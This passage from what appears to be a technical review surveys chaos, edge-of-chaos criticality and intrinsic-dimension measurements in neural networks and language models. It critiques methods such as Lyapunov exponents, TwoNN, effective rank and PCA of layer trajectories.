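For many of the networks, the software library that supplied them offers an older and a newer set of weights for the same architecture. The newer weights were more accurate, by a median of 2.8 percentage points, and usually had a lower maximum singular value. Architecture alone therefore doesn't explain the relationship, but the scale of the outputs still could.

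Vock and Meisel also intervened directly by training a small network with two hidden layers on handwritten digits and penalizing it for moving away from a target exponent. They tried targets of −0.2, 0 and 0.2 and several penalty strengths. Accuracy was highest when the exponent was near zero and the penalty was moderate, and the penalty helped with all four initialization methods. This is better evidence that the exponent matters, although the network was very shallow.

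They also studied model collapse, the decline in quality when generative models learn from the output of earlier models. They trained 40 generations of a small image generator, each on digits produced by the one before. The exponents started slightly above zero, approached zero around generations 15 to 25, and then became negative as the outputs became nearly identical. Adding a penalty on the exponent prevented the collapse. After 40 generations, a classifier could still identify the digits with 94.7% accuracy, compared with 10% without the penalty. But the generator trained without the penalty came closest to a zero exponent while its output was getting worse. And a generator that produces the same image for every input is by definition insensitive to its input, so the negative exponent is partly just another description of the collapse.

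### A layer that runs many times

In a looped model, one layer runs repeatedly on its own output. This is closer to a textbook dynamical system than an ordinary transformer is, because the rule stays the same at every step and the process can continue for as long as one likes. Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, studied a loop with this update:

X(t+1) = RMSNorm(X(t) + η · (C + A(X(t))))

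X holds all the token vectors, C is the original input, A is attention and η is a step size. RMSNorm rescales each token's vector to length one and multiplies each entry by a learned factor.

They proved a limit on how much one step can stretch a disturbance. If every token's vector has length at least R before normalisation, the largest singular value is at most

(γ/R) · (1 + η·s)

where γ is the largest learned factor in absolute value and s is the largest singular value of attention's Jacobian. With γ = 1, R = 2, η = 1 and s = 3, the limit is 2, compared with 4 without normalisation. The longer the vectors become, the more normalisation shrinks a disturbance.

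The main task was to solve Sudoku puzzles. Tomihari and Karakida trained the models with 16 loops, then tested them with more loops and on puzzles from a different dataset. When they varied the step size, the size of the weights and other settings, the exponents of models with normalisation clustered around zero, and only these models reached high accuracy. The successful ones had a largest exponent of about 0.1, which is slightly chaotic, and small changes to their initial states led to different trajectories. Models with symmetric weights, which make the state settle, had negative exponents and lower accuracy.

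An exponent of 0.1 multiplies a disturbance by about 5 over 16 loops and by about 22,000 over 100. The exponent's long-run value would hardly matter in an ordinary transformer with a few dozen layers, but a looped model can run long enough for it to have an effect.

These results come closer to showing that a trained network works best at the edge of chaos, because the models fell on both sides of zero and performed best near it. Normalisation complicates the interpretation, since it could help training in other ways. Two experiments with training penalties give some further support. A penalty that pushed the largest singular value of each weight matrix towards one improved accuracy, while a penalty that favoured symmetric weights made the dynamics more convergent and lowered accuracy.

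The model lacks several parts of a language model: MLPs, positional encoding (information about token order) and the mask that stops tokens from attending to later ones. Tomihari and Karakida observed similar exponents in image classification and language modelling, but the evidence linking the exponent to accuracy comes from Sudoku.

### From one token to the next

To study dynamics over token time, Jaca and colleagues had the 1.5-billion-parameter model write long answers with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. They added tiny random vectors to the prompt's embeddings and compared the resulting texts and hidden states with one another.

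In about 90% of the pairs, both runs began with identical tokens. While the tokens matched, the distance between the runs' hidden states sometimes shrank, which gives a negative exponent. Once the runs chose different tokens, their hidden states quickly moved apart until the distance stopped growing. Exponential curves fitted this pattern poorly, so the researchers also recorded the number of tokens before the first difference. The separation was more gradual when they compared sentence embeddings, which summarise the meaning of whole sentences.

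Greedy decoding explains why the change is so sudden. A small disturbance slightly changes the next-token scores (logits), but the chosen token stays the same unless the top two are nearly tied. When both runs choose the same token, they start the next step with the same embedding. The difference between them then remains only in the stored states of earlier tokens, which later tokens read through attention.

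Restricting attention to a window of the most recent tokens showed how the disturbance travels. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never diverged. With a very short window, they diverged almost at once. With a medium window, they often did not diverge at all, because the disturbed prompt had left the window before any token changed. With a long window, the runs did diverge, but later than with a very short one.

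Two runs can diverge even if the disturbance between them doesn't grow exponentially. Suppose the disturbance always changes the gap between the top two logits by 0.001. If one token in a thousand is close enough to a tie for this to change which token is chosen, the runs will diverge after about 1,000 tokens on average.

The two explanations differ in how much a smaller disturbance would delay divergence. With exponential growth at a rate of 0.1 per token, a disturbance ten times smaller would delay it by only 23 tokens. With near-ties and no growth, divergence would take about ten times as long. Varying the size of the disturbance over several orders of magnitude could distinguish the two, but Jaca and colleagues could not do this because they ran the model in half precision, where activations between 0.5 and 1 can only take values about 0.0005 apart. Their main disturbances had a total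 length of 0.00035 or 0.0004, so rounding probably affected them.

The experiment shows that very small changes can lead to different texts, but not that text generation has a positive Lyapunov exponent. Farid lists measuring that exponent as an open problem.

### The dimension of a generated trajectory

A chaotic system often ends up on a fractal set with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Jaca and colleagues looked for such a set by estimating the correlation dimension of the path that the hidden state takes as the text grows. They measured the share of pairs of points on the path that are closer than a distance ε. If this share grows like ε^D, the correlation dimension is D. For points spread evenly over a flat sheet, doubling ε quadruples the share, so D is 2.

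After the first layer, the hidden states behaved much like random vectors, apart from repeated tokens. At the last layer, their dimension was much lower, and far below the 1,536 coordinates of the state. The measured dimension depended on how the researchers measured distance, so they treat it as a sign of structure rather than a precise value. Sampling tokens at a temperature of 0.6 instead of decoding greedily disrupted the pattern at the last layer.

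The length of the text limits the dimension this method can detect. The context held at most 3,096 tokens, which gives about 4.8 million pairs. Measuring a dimension D over a tenfold range of distances requires at least 10^D pairs, so the estimate could not exceed about 6.7 over such a range even if the true dimension were in the hundreds. The comparison with random vectors suggests that the structure at the last layer is real, but not that chaos produces it. A random walk in many dimensions has a correlation dimension of 2, although it is not deterministic. Text that drifts slowly between topics could produce a similarly low estimate, as could the repetition that is common under greedy decoding.

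### Sampling temperature as a control parameter

A language model divides its logits by a temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a higher temperature makes its choice of tokens more random. Farid recounts that in 2024 Nakaishi and colleagues varied the temperature of GPT-2 and found repetitive text at low temperatures and incoherent text at high ones. At the transition between the two, correlations between parts of the text fell off as a power of the distance between them, much as they do in natural language. Power-law correlations are a standard sign of a critical point.

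This is the most direct evidence for criticality in a trained language model. But it concerns the statistics of texts rather than the growth of disturbances, so it doesn't show that the network is at the edge of chaos. The transition also depends on a setting the user chooses. In the same year, 2024, Arnold and colleagues proposed statistical methods for detecting such transitions from a model's outputs.

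Farid later mapped the temperature range between repetition and incoherence for GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, using three 200-token samples for each of 40 prompts at every temperature. A text counted as repetitive if it repeated more four-token sequences than 95% of human-written passages, and as incoherent if it was less predictable to a separate language model than 90% of those passages. In GPT-2, most texts were looping or repetitive below a temperature of about 0.67, and most were incoherent above 0.88. The share of coherent texts peaked at 82% at a temperature of 0.8 and was below 25% at 0.6 and 0.9.

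The lower boundary arises because a model at low temperature rarely escapes a repeating phrase. If the best alternative token has a logit Δ below that of the token that continues the phrase, the probability of leaving the loop at that token is about e^(−Δ/T) at a low temperature T. The gap grows with each repetition until it levels off, at a median of 4.2 in GPT-2. With this gap, the chance of escape at the weakest point of the loop is about 1 in 36,000 at a temperature of 0.4 and 1 in 190 at 0.8.

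Longer texts give a model more chances to escape a repetitive loop, so the temperature boundary between repetitive and varied text depends on length. Farid calculated the temperature at which a loop has an even chance of lasting for a given number of repetitions. In GPT-2, the median fell from 0.67 for a single repetition to 0.40 for 1,024. At a true phase transition, the boundary would settle at a fixed temperature as the text got longer, but this one keeps falling, roughly in proportion to 1/ln N for N repetitions. A change from repetitive to varied text is therefore not enough to show criticality, though this result doesn't rule out the transition that Nakaishi and colleagues identified from correlations instead of loops.

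The pattern also differs between models. The coherent range was wider in larger Pythia models. Farid tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, on 18 arithmetic word problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens. The model reached the answer in 61% of attempts at a temperature of 0.6, the setting its developer recommends, compared with 28% at 0.2 and 22% at 1.0. At 0.2 it kept rephrasing the same step, without repeating it exactly, until it ran out of tokens.

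### Finite depth and discrete tokens

A phase transition is sharp only in an infinite system, but physicists can study it in finite ones by measuring systems of several sizes and checking whether the results change with size as theory predicts. This method is called finite-size scaling. *Absorbing Phase Transitions* (2023) applied it to fully connected and convolutional networks with random weights and found a well-defined transition from order to chaos even at finite size. So a limited number of layers doesn't by itself rule out criticality.

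Trained models are difficult to study because researchers cannot change one property and leave the rest alone. Developers train each size separately, and larger models are usually both deeper and wider. Comparing exponents between sizes can also mislead. Farid's two trained models stretch a disturbance by a similar total amount, roughly a thousandfold, but the larger model's exponent per layer is about half as large, mainly because the growth is spread over 12 layers instead of 6. If this pattern continued in larger models, their exponents would approach zero with depth even though the models were no less sensitive overall.

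Looped models avoid this problem because the same layer can run for any number of steps. This is one reason to give Tomihari and Karakida's results more weight as evidence for the edge of chaos. For ordinary language models, the measurements across layers show sensitivity, and the relative growth calculated from Pythia is compatible with criticality but doesn't test for it. A test would involve continuously varying a property such as the strength of the residual updates and checking whether the model's response peaks near that property's normal value.

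Discrete tokens are a more basic obstacle in token time. A Lyapunov exponent describes how fast arbitrarily small disturbances grow or shrink, but the smallest possible change to a text is one token. Jones removed this limit by feeding averaged embeddings back into the model, but the resulting system differs from ordinary generation. For ordinary generation, one can instead ask how likely a disturbance of a given size is to change the next token, and how far the texts diverge once it does.

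## How many dimensions do a language model's activations occupy?

Published estimates range from fewer than ten dimensions to several thousand, even for models of similar width. Much of the disagreement arises because some measures count the directions in which activations vary, while others count the coordinates needed to locate a point on a curved surface. The estimates also depend on which activations researchers collect.

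### Counting directions in a spectrum

The variances λ_i along the principal directions of a cloud of activations, sorted from largest to smallest, form its spectrum. The simplest measure is the number of directions it takes to reach a chosen share of the total variance, usually 90% or 95%. Two other measures need no threshold, the participation ratio (PR) and the effective rank (ER):

PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

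ER = exp(−Σ p_i · ln p_i), where p_i = λ_i / Σ λ_j

Both equal 1 if all the variance lies in one direction, and d if it is equal in d directions.

Suppose a cloud of activations has a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in each of 99 others. The total variance is 199, and covering 90% of it takes the large direction and 80 of the small ones, or 81 in all. The squared variances add up to 10,099, so the participation ratio is 199²/10,099, or about 3.9. The large direction's share of the variance is 0.503 and each small one's is 0.005. The entropy of these shares is 2.98, so the effective rank is exp(2.98), or about 19.7.

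The same cloud has 81, 3.9 or 19.7 dimensions, depending on the measure. Without the large direction, the participation ratio and the effective rank would both be 99. The large direction lowers the participation ratio more than the effective rank because the participation ratio squares the variances, which makes the small directions almost negligible. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that the two measures can disagree when a spectrum has a heavy tail, because entropy is more sensitive to the tail. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) calls the participation ratio a "hard" rank and the entropy-based measure a "soft" one, and reports both.

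| Spectrum | Directions for 90% of variance | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 variances of 1 | 90 | 99 | 99 |
| One of 100, 99 of 1 | 81 | 3.9 | 19.7 |
| One of 10,000, 99 of 1 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.1 |
| 4,096 variances proportional to 1/i | about 1,680 | 48 | about 430 |
| 4,096 variances proportional to 1/i² | 6 | 2.5 | 5.1 |

The term "effective rank" has more than one definition. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) calculates it from the singular values of the activation matrix. If the activations have a mean of zero, these values are proportional to the square roots of the variances. For the cloud with one large direction, this version gives 88 instead of 19.7.

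A few tokens can give one direction a very large variance. Suppose activations have a variance of 1 in each of 4,096 directions, except that one token in a thousand has a value of 1,000 in one direction. This adds about 1,000 to that direction's variance. The participation ratio falls from 4,096 to 26 and the effective rank to about 1,300, although 99.9% of the tokens are as spread out as before. The number of directions needed to capture 90% of the variance hardly changes, from 3,687 to 3,587.

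Language models often have a few tokens with extremely long vectors. *NerVE* (2026), a study of spectra inside MLPs, points out that spectral entropy (the logarithm of the effective rank) approaches zero when one variance is far larger than the rest, and interprets this as a collapsed or low-rank representation. But if a few tokens cause the low value, the other tokens may not have collapsed. Such outliers may partly explain why two directions hold 90% of the variance in GPT-2 small, so it would help to know how many directions are needed to reach 90% without the longest vectors.

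Forgetting to subtract the mean has a similar effect. If a cloud of activations has a variance of 1 in each of 100 directions and its mean has length 10, skipping the subtraction adds 10² = 100 to the value in the direction of the mean. The spectrum then has one value of 101 and 99 values of 1, which is almost the same as the spectrum in the example above.

### The slope of the spectrum

Many spectra fall off gradually, roughly as a power law:

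λ_i ∝ i^(−α)

On a plot with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope −α. A larger α means the variance is concentrated in fewer directions. In the table, raising α from 1 to 2 reduces the effective rank from about 430 to 5.

Interest in this exponent comes largely from neuroscience. In 2019, Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice as the animals viewed 2,800 natural images. The variances of the responses followed a power law with an exponent close to 1. They also proved that if the images vary along d dimensions, the exponent must be greater than 1 + 2/d for the response to be a smooth function of the image. If the spectrum fell more slowly, fine details would account for so much of the variance that a tiny change to an image could greatly change the response. For natural images, d is large and the limit is close to 1, so the cortex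 seems to use about as many directions as it can while keeping the response smooth. The spectrum became steeper when the mice saw simpler images with fewer dimensions, as the theory predicts.

This limit doesn't carry over directly to language models, because text doesn't vary smoothly from one token to the next. But the exponent is still a useful description, and it is less sensitive to a single outlier than the participation ratio is, because the outlier moves only the first point on the plot. The exponent is meaningful only when the plotted spectrum is roughly a straight line, which rules out a spectrum with one large value followed by 99 equal ones.

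### One coordinate, a hundred directions

All these measures are linear, which means that they count straight directions, so they can far exceed the intrinsic dimension of a curved set of points. The circle that Poole and colleagues passed through random networks was one example. A more extreme one is the closed curve

x(t) = (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 50t, sin 50t)

as t goes from 0 to 2π. Each of the 100 coordinates has a variance of ½, and no two of them are correlated. The participation ratio and the effective rank are therefore both 100, the highest possible. Yet the single number t determines every point, so the intrinsic dimension is 1.

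The usual way to estimate intrinsic dimension is to measure how far each point is from its nearest neighbours. The two-nearest-neighbour method (TwoNN) uses the ratio μ of the distance to the second-nearest neighbour to the distance to the nearest. If the density of points is constant nearby, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches to the second. In k dimensions, a ball whose radius is smaller by a factor x has x^(−k) of the volume, so μ is greater than x with probability x^(−k). The average of ln μ is then 1/k, and for n points the estimate is

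k = n / Σ ln μ_i

A typical ratio is 1.65 in two dimensions, 1.05 in 20 and 1.001 in 1,000, so at high dimensions the method has to distinguish nearly identical ratios. A related method, the maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE), averages over several neighbours, and another, GRIDE, compares more distant ones, such as the 32nd and the 64th.

The sample has to be dense enough for neighbours to be close together on the surface. TwoNN would estimate a dimension close to 1 from 10,000 random points on the closed curve, but well above 1 from only 20 points, because the nearest point in space would often be far away along the curve.

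### Estimates for language models

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) applied TwoNN to six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with widths from 768 to 2,048. In each model, the estimated dimension rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell. The peaks were between 19.2 and 22.1, or 1–3% of the width. MLE gave higher peaks, between 23 and 30, and final-layer values between 11 and 17.

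Other studies also report low dimensions, but for different sets of activations. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions to 28 open-weight models and collected the activation of the last token, from which the model predicts its answer. The estimated dimensions mostly fell between 5 and 37, in models with widths from 768 to 4,096. The estimates for MLP outputs peaked clearly in the middle layers, while those for the residual stream changed more gradually.

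Joshi and colleagues also converted each layer's activations directly into next-token predictions to see at which layer the correct answer emerged. On one set of science questions, accuracy always rose most sharply just after the peak in dimension, which they describe as a correlation. They also found that dimension is a poor predictor of a model's performance. In the LLaMA family, lower dimension in the final layer correlated with higher accuracy, but the correlation disappeared when they considered only models that beat the baseline.

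Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, reports an intrinsic dimension of about 20–25 for reasoning in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, across law, science, mathematics and code. Anderson calculated this from the final-layer activation of the last prompt token, before the model had written any reasoning, so the estimate describes how the questions differ at that point, not the path the reasoning takes.

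Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, followed the path that activations take during generation by recording the newest token's activation at each layer at every step. The intrinsic dimension of these paths fell with depth, often to below ten. Each step adds one token to the same text, so successive points on a path are closely related, and it isn't surprising that a path has fewer dimensions than a set of activations from unrelated prompts. Lower dimension did not reliably go with better reasoning here either.

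*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) reports a phase of high intrinsic dimension around this peak in five models and on three datasets. In this phase, the activations first represent the complete linguistic content of the input, first become useful for other tasks, and can predict the activations of other models. Models that reached the phase at an earlier layer were better at predicting text. These results suggest that the rise in dimension reflects something important about the computation, even if the estimates of dimension are wrong.

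### Are the estimates too low?

These dimension estimates are probably too low. If 1,800 points fill a 20-dimensional ball evenly, the nearest neighbour of the point at the centre is typically about 69% of the radius away. Reducing this to 10% would take about 10^20 points. With only 1,800 points, the assumption of constant density around each point fails, because the point's neighbourhood extends across most of the cloud. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, tested TwoNN and MLE on artificial data of known dimension and found that the underestimate grows drastically as the true dimension rises.

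Mabrok had about 1,800 activations per layer, so this bias matters for the peaks near 20, but it probably doesn't explain them completely. By a rough calculation, TwoNN would give an estimate of around 150 for 1,800 points from a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in 768 directions. The activations must have some structure that lowers the estimate, such as a few directions that account for most of the distance between points. Directions with little variance hardly change those distances, so the activations can still vary in many other directions when the estimate is low.

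Researchers often respond to the bias by treating the estimates as lower bounds and comparing only their pattern across layers. Schulte and Rügamer argue that the pattern is wrong too. Almost every part of a neural network is a Lipschitz map, which stretches the distance between two points by at most some fixed factor L. If a certain number of small balls covers a set of points, the same number of balls, each with L times the radius, covers the set after the map. Dimension is defined by how fast the number of balls needed grows as the balls shrink, and the map cannot make this number grow faster. The true intrinsic dimension therefore cannot rise from one layer to the next.

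This is a strong objection to the rise in image classifiers, where each layer's activation depends only on the previous one. It is weaker for language models because most studies use only the last token's activation, while the proof covers all the tokens' vectors together. Attention adds information from earlier tokens to the last token's activation, so the dimension of that activation can rise without contradicting the proof. For example, in a model that encodes token positions only inside attention, prompts that all end in "the" start with the same last-token vector, but these vectors differ after the first attention layer.

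Schulte and Rügamer's second argument is specific to language models. A finite vocabulary allows only finitely many prompts of a given length, and any finite set of points has an intrinsic dimension of zero. This is correct, but it applies only at distances smaller than the gaps between points. Similarly, a photograph printed as separate dots has dimension zero under a microscope but looks two-dimensional from a normal distance. Estimates for language models describe the shape of the cloud of activations at some larger scale, and an estimate means little unless that scale is given.

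Schulte and Rügamer collected activations for 10,000 Wikipedia prompts from Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. The dimension estimates rose in the early layers because the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which brought their ratios closer to 1. For example, if two distances grow from 1.0 and 1.2 to 2.0 and 2.2, their ratio falls from 1.2 to 1.1, and the dimension implied by this pair rises from about 5.5 to 10.5. If all distances had doubled, the ratio would have stayed the same.

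The entropy of the spectrum also rose in the early layers and fell in later ones, much as the estimated intrinsic dimension did. The simplest reading is that variance first spreads over more directions and then concentrates again. The high-dimensional phase that Cheng and colleagues found could therefore be a real change in how variance is distributed, rather than a change in intrinsic dimension.

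### How the choice of text changes the answer

Even with a perfect estimator, the measured dimension would depend on which activations were sampled. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compares nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B. In ordinary text, nouns had a much higher intrinsic dimension in nearly every layer. When the researchers instead used 25 different words of each kind and 400 examples of each word, prepositions had the higher dimension. The result for ordinary text therefore may not reflect a greater variety of meaning in nouns.

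The reversal happens because activations of the same word cluster together. If a dataset has 400 examples of each word and the estimator uses the 128 nearest neighbours, all the neighbours can be examples of the same word. The estimate then describes how one word varies with context. With only four examples per word, most of the neighbours have to be other words, so the estimate describes the vocabulary instead. For N examples of n different words, the change begins when the number of neighbours k reaches N/n. This formula has no adjustable parameters, and it matched the measurements at neighbourhood sizes from 16 to 512.

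It also explains the original comparison. Each sample had 10,000 activations. The noun sample covered more than 2,600 nouns, with fewer than four activations per noun on average, while the preposition sample covered only about 43 prepositions, with about 230 activations each. Because the estimator used 128 neighbours, it measured differences between words in the noun sample and mostly differences between contexts in the preposition sample.

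The variety of subject matter in a dataset also affects the intrinsic dimension. Ma and colleagues started with one type of question and added others until they had 13, and the dimension rose as they did so. An estimate for "reasoning" or "language" as a whole therefore depends on how many kinds of it the dataset contains.

Linear counts are also limited by sample size, because n points can vary in at most n − 1 directions. Anderson concluded that code has the most compact representation because 95% of the variance took only 92–115 directions, compared with 235–237 for science. But there were only 164 coding problems and 500 science questions, so the limits were 163 and 499 directions. Comparing equal numbers of questions from each domain would remove this difference. Mathematics, with 7,473 problems, needed 501 directions in both models, and so did law in the smaller one. Identical values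 in models with different widths suggest that the calculation stopped at 500 directions. If so, the reported 45% fall for law, from 501 to 274, starts from a number that is only a lower limit.

### Three phases of training

Comparing checkpoints from a model's training avoids some of these difficulties, because researchers can pass the same texts through each one. Li, Agrawal and colleagues did this in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, using 15,000 text sequences and two model families, Pythia and OLMo-2. They measured the effective rank and power-law exponent of the last token's activations at the final layer. The training loss fell almost steadily, but the geometry went through three phases.

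Early in training, while the learning rate was still increasing, the activations quickly collapsed onto a few dominant directions. Their effective rank then grew by a factor of two to three. Later it fell again as variance became concentrated in the leading directions, although OLMo-2 7B showed signs of further expansion and contraction late in training. These three phases appeared in models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, in intermediate layers as well as the last layer.

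Li and colleagues compared these phases with what the models were learning. They measured how closely the models' predictions matched those of an n-gram model, which predicts the next token from how often each token followed the preceding few in the training data. Agreement rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, then stayed level or fell slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mainly during the later contraction. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose in both phases. These results fit the idea that models first memorise short phrases and then learn to use longer contexts, but the evidence is correlational.

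A small model shows one way the phases could arise. It uses a linear map to turn each input into a few features, predicts a class from them, and is trained with the same loss function as a language model. Frequent classes separate first, which aligns the features with a few directions. The features then expand as predictions for these classes become more confident. Rare classes separate last, and because there are fewer features than classes, they have to reuse existing directions. The strongest directions grow fastest, so the effective rank falls. All three phases appeared only when some classes were more common than others and there were fewer features than classes. Both conditions hold in language models, whose vocabularies are much larger than their widths.

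Later training continued to change the effective rank. In a Llama-based 8B model, the effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and during preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. It fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. After this stage, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before with 16 attempts at each, but fewer with 256. Li and colleagues interpret this as a loss of variety in the solutions the model tries.

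A model with a lower effective rank can still need more than its leading directions. When Li and colleagues kept only the top ten directions of Pythia-1B, its accuracy on SciQ fell from 84% to 23%.

### The rank of what a model predicts

Another approach is to look for low-rank structure in a model's predictions instead of its activations. A model's logits are a linear function of its final activation. A table of logits with a row for each prompt and a column for each possible next token therefore can't have a rank higher than the model's width, even if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. But this limit doesn't cover predictions of later tokens, because the model computes a new activation for each of them from the whole context.

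Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, extended the table to longer continuations. Each row is still a prompt, but each column is now a possible continuation paired with a token that could follow it. If this table has rank d, d numbers summarise everything about a prompt that affects any of the continuations. They proved that a model with exactly this property is equivalent to a simple recurrent model that keeps a state of d numbers and applies a linear map to it for each new token.

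The measured tables had up to 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations, with the 50 most likely next tokens in each case. The i-th singular value fell as i^(−α), with α = 0.536 in OLMo-7b and α = 0.374 in OLMo-1b before training. The total squared size of a table is the sum of its squared singular values, which fall as i^(−2α), so it stays finite for an infinite table only if α is greater than ½. Above ½, some fixed number of directions can approximate a table of any size to a given accuracy, while below ½ the number has to grow with the table.

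The exponent is only just above ½, however, so the fixed number can be enormous. If the power law held exactly, the top 500 directions of a table with 10,000 would hold about 76% of the total squared size in the trained model, compared with 42% in the untrained one. In an endless table, reaching 90% in the trained model would take tens of trillions of directions. "Low-rank" here means that the number of directions needed for a given accuracy levels off as the table grows, not that the number is small.

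A text-generation test gives better evidence that the structure matters. Golowich and colleagues expressed one prompt's row as a weighted sum of the rows of other prompts. They then generated a continuation of the first prompt without showing that prompt to the model. At each step, they added the text generated so far to each of the other prompts, combined the model's logits using the same weights, and sampled a token. Over 15 tokens, the KL divergence between these predictions and OLMo-1b's predictions for the real prompt totaled 2.85, compared with 17.8 when the model could see only a short stretch of recent text. The method still worked when the other prompts were random strings of tokens, with a total of 4.95.

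### More features than dimensions

The number of dimensions can be larger or smaller than the number of things that a model represents. A single quantity can spread over 100 directions, as the closed curve shows. Many features can also share a few dimensions if only a few of the features are active at a time, which researchers call superposition. In 2022, Elhage and other researchers at Anthropic showed that small networks learn to do this when their input features are sparse.

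For example, five features can point to the corners of a regular pentagon in a plane. If exactly one feature is active at a time, a probe can identify it by finding which of the five directions best matches the activation. The correct direction scores 1 and the next best scores 0.31. If all five features are equally common, the activations have a participation ratio of exactly 2.

A real model has much more room. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine that is typically about 1/64 in magnitude. Among a million random directions, the closest to any given one would typically have a cosine of only about 0.08. Suppose each feature has its own random direction and an active feature has strength 1. If 50 other features are active when a probe reads a feature, they add an error of about √50/64, or 0.11, and the probe can still tell whether the feature is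 on. If 4,096 others are active, the error is typically as large as the feature itself.

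## What do methods from systems neuroscience show, and when do they mislead?

Systems neuroscience studies how large groups of neurons work together. Researchers used to record one neuron at a time and ask what it responded to. The extreme form of this view was the "grandmother cell", a neuron that fires only for one's grandmother. But many neurons respond to mixtures of things, and researchers can now record thousands at once, so they began to treat the joint activity of N neurons as a point moving through an N-dimensional space. In the motor system, for example, population activity moves to a suitable starting state before a movement begins, and in some cases it returns there after a disturbance.

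The neuroscientist Mark Humphries distinguishes a weak principle, that reducing the number of dimensions is a convenient way to summarise a neural recording, from a strong principle, that the brain computes with those few dimensions. He shows that innocuous-looking choices in the analysis can make either principle appear true. The same problem arises when researchers apply these methods to language models.

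### Following a path

The simplest population method is principal component analysis (PCA). Its input is a table of activity with one row per moment and one column per neuron. Researchers compute the directions along which the rows vary most, called principal components, and plot the rows along the top two or three to show the activity as a path over time.

Fernando and Guitchounts applied this method to Llama 3.1 8B in *Transformer Dynamics* (2025), a year before their work on Jacobians. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each of 1,000 short Wikipedia excerpts, before attention and before the MLP in each of the 32 layers. Each text therefore gives a path of 64 points in 4,096 dimensions. The paths of different texts followed similar curves when plotted along the top two components.

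Individual coordinates were also strongly correlated from one point to the next, above 0.8 even in the earliest layers. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so every coordinate keeps most of its earlier value. Even if an update is unrelated to the current value and has a standard deviation 75% as large, the correlation between old and new values is 1/√(1 + 0.75²) = 0.8. Fernando and Guitchounts call the strong correlations unexpected because no coordinate of the stream is special, but the same reasoning applies to every coordinate, however one rotates the space.

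The curve may not reflect any structure in the computation either. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied paths in which each step adds an independent random vector. They proved that, for long walks in many dimensions, component k holds a share of the variance equal to

6 / (π²k²)

The first two principal components hold 61% and 15% of a random walk's variance, and its participation ratio is 2.5, even in a million dimensions. At step t of n, the walk's position along component k is proportional to cos(πkt/n), so it moves from one end to the other along the first component and goes out and back along the second. Because cos 2u = 2cos²u − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola.

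*The purposeful drunkard*, a blog post about this effect, describes how people misread plots of layer activations in this way. They interpreted one component as a behaviour that develops with depth and the other as a behaviour that peaks in the middle layers.

Averaging over 1,000 texts would largely cancel steps that differed randomly between texts, so the curve in Llama shows that the texts share some steps. But each layer adds its own average update to every text, and adding up 63 unrelated averages also produces a random walk. Such curves can still carry information. In the discussion below the post, one researcher reports that for processes that develop in stages, the turning point of the second component tended to fall at the midpoint of development.

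Randomness isn't necessary for the effect. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss work by Shinn, who showed that PCA produces oscillating components from any smooth signals of limited length. Small differences in timing have a similar effect, as *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows with a simple example. Suppose every neuron follows the same bump-shaped signal z(t), but neuron i has its own strength a_i and a small time shift τ_i. Its activity is then

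a_i · z(t + τ_i) ≈ a_i · z(t) + a_i · τ_i · z′(t)

There is only one signal, but its derivative z′ appears as a second component.

### Looking for rotations

In 2012, Churchland and colleagues reported that activity in the motor cortex of monkeys rotates as the animals reach for a target. Their method, jPCA, takes activity x that PCA has already reduced to a few components and fits its velocity with a linear rule, dx/dt = Mx, where M is restricted so that Mᵀ = −M. It returns a set of planes and a speed of rotation in each. Because a matrix restricted this way can only produce rotations, jPCA returns them for any input, and Dyer and Kording warn that it can find them where none exist. Comparing the fit with that of an unrestricted matrix is therefore important.

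Fernando and Guitchounts looked for rotations differently. They plotted the value of each of the 4,096 coordinates against its rate of change from layer to layer, and added up how far the path turned. The average was 10.74 full rotations, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. They say the paths resemble unstable periodic orbits.

This choice of axes produces rotations by itself. When the gradient is positive, the value is rising, so the path moves right in the upper half of the plot and left in the lower half. The path of any value that rises and falls will therefore tend to circle clockwise.

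A random walk with independent Gaussian steps turns by an average of 1/(4√2), or about 0.177, of a full rotation at each step, if the gradient is estimated from the two neighbouring points. A path of 64 points has 62 such turns, which gives 11.0 rotations, close to the measured 10.74. The measured rotation is therefore about what one would expect if the layers' updates were independent of one another. The shuffled control doesn't rule this out, because shuffling would also destroy the continuity of a random walk. Fernando and Guitchounts left out the periodic orbits in a later, shorter version of the paper.

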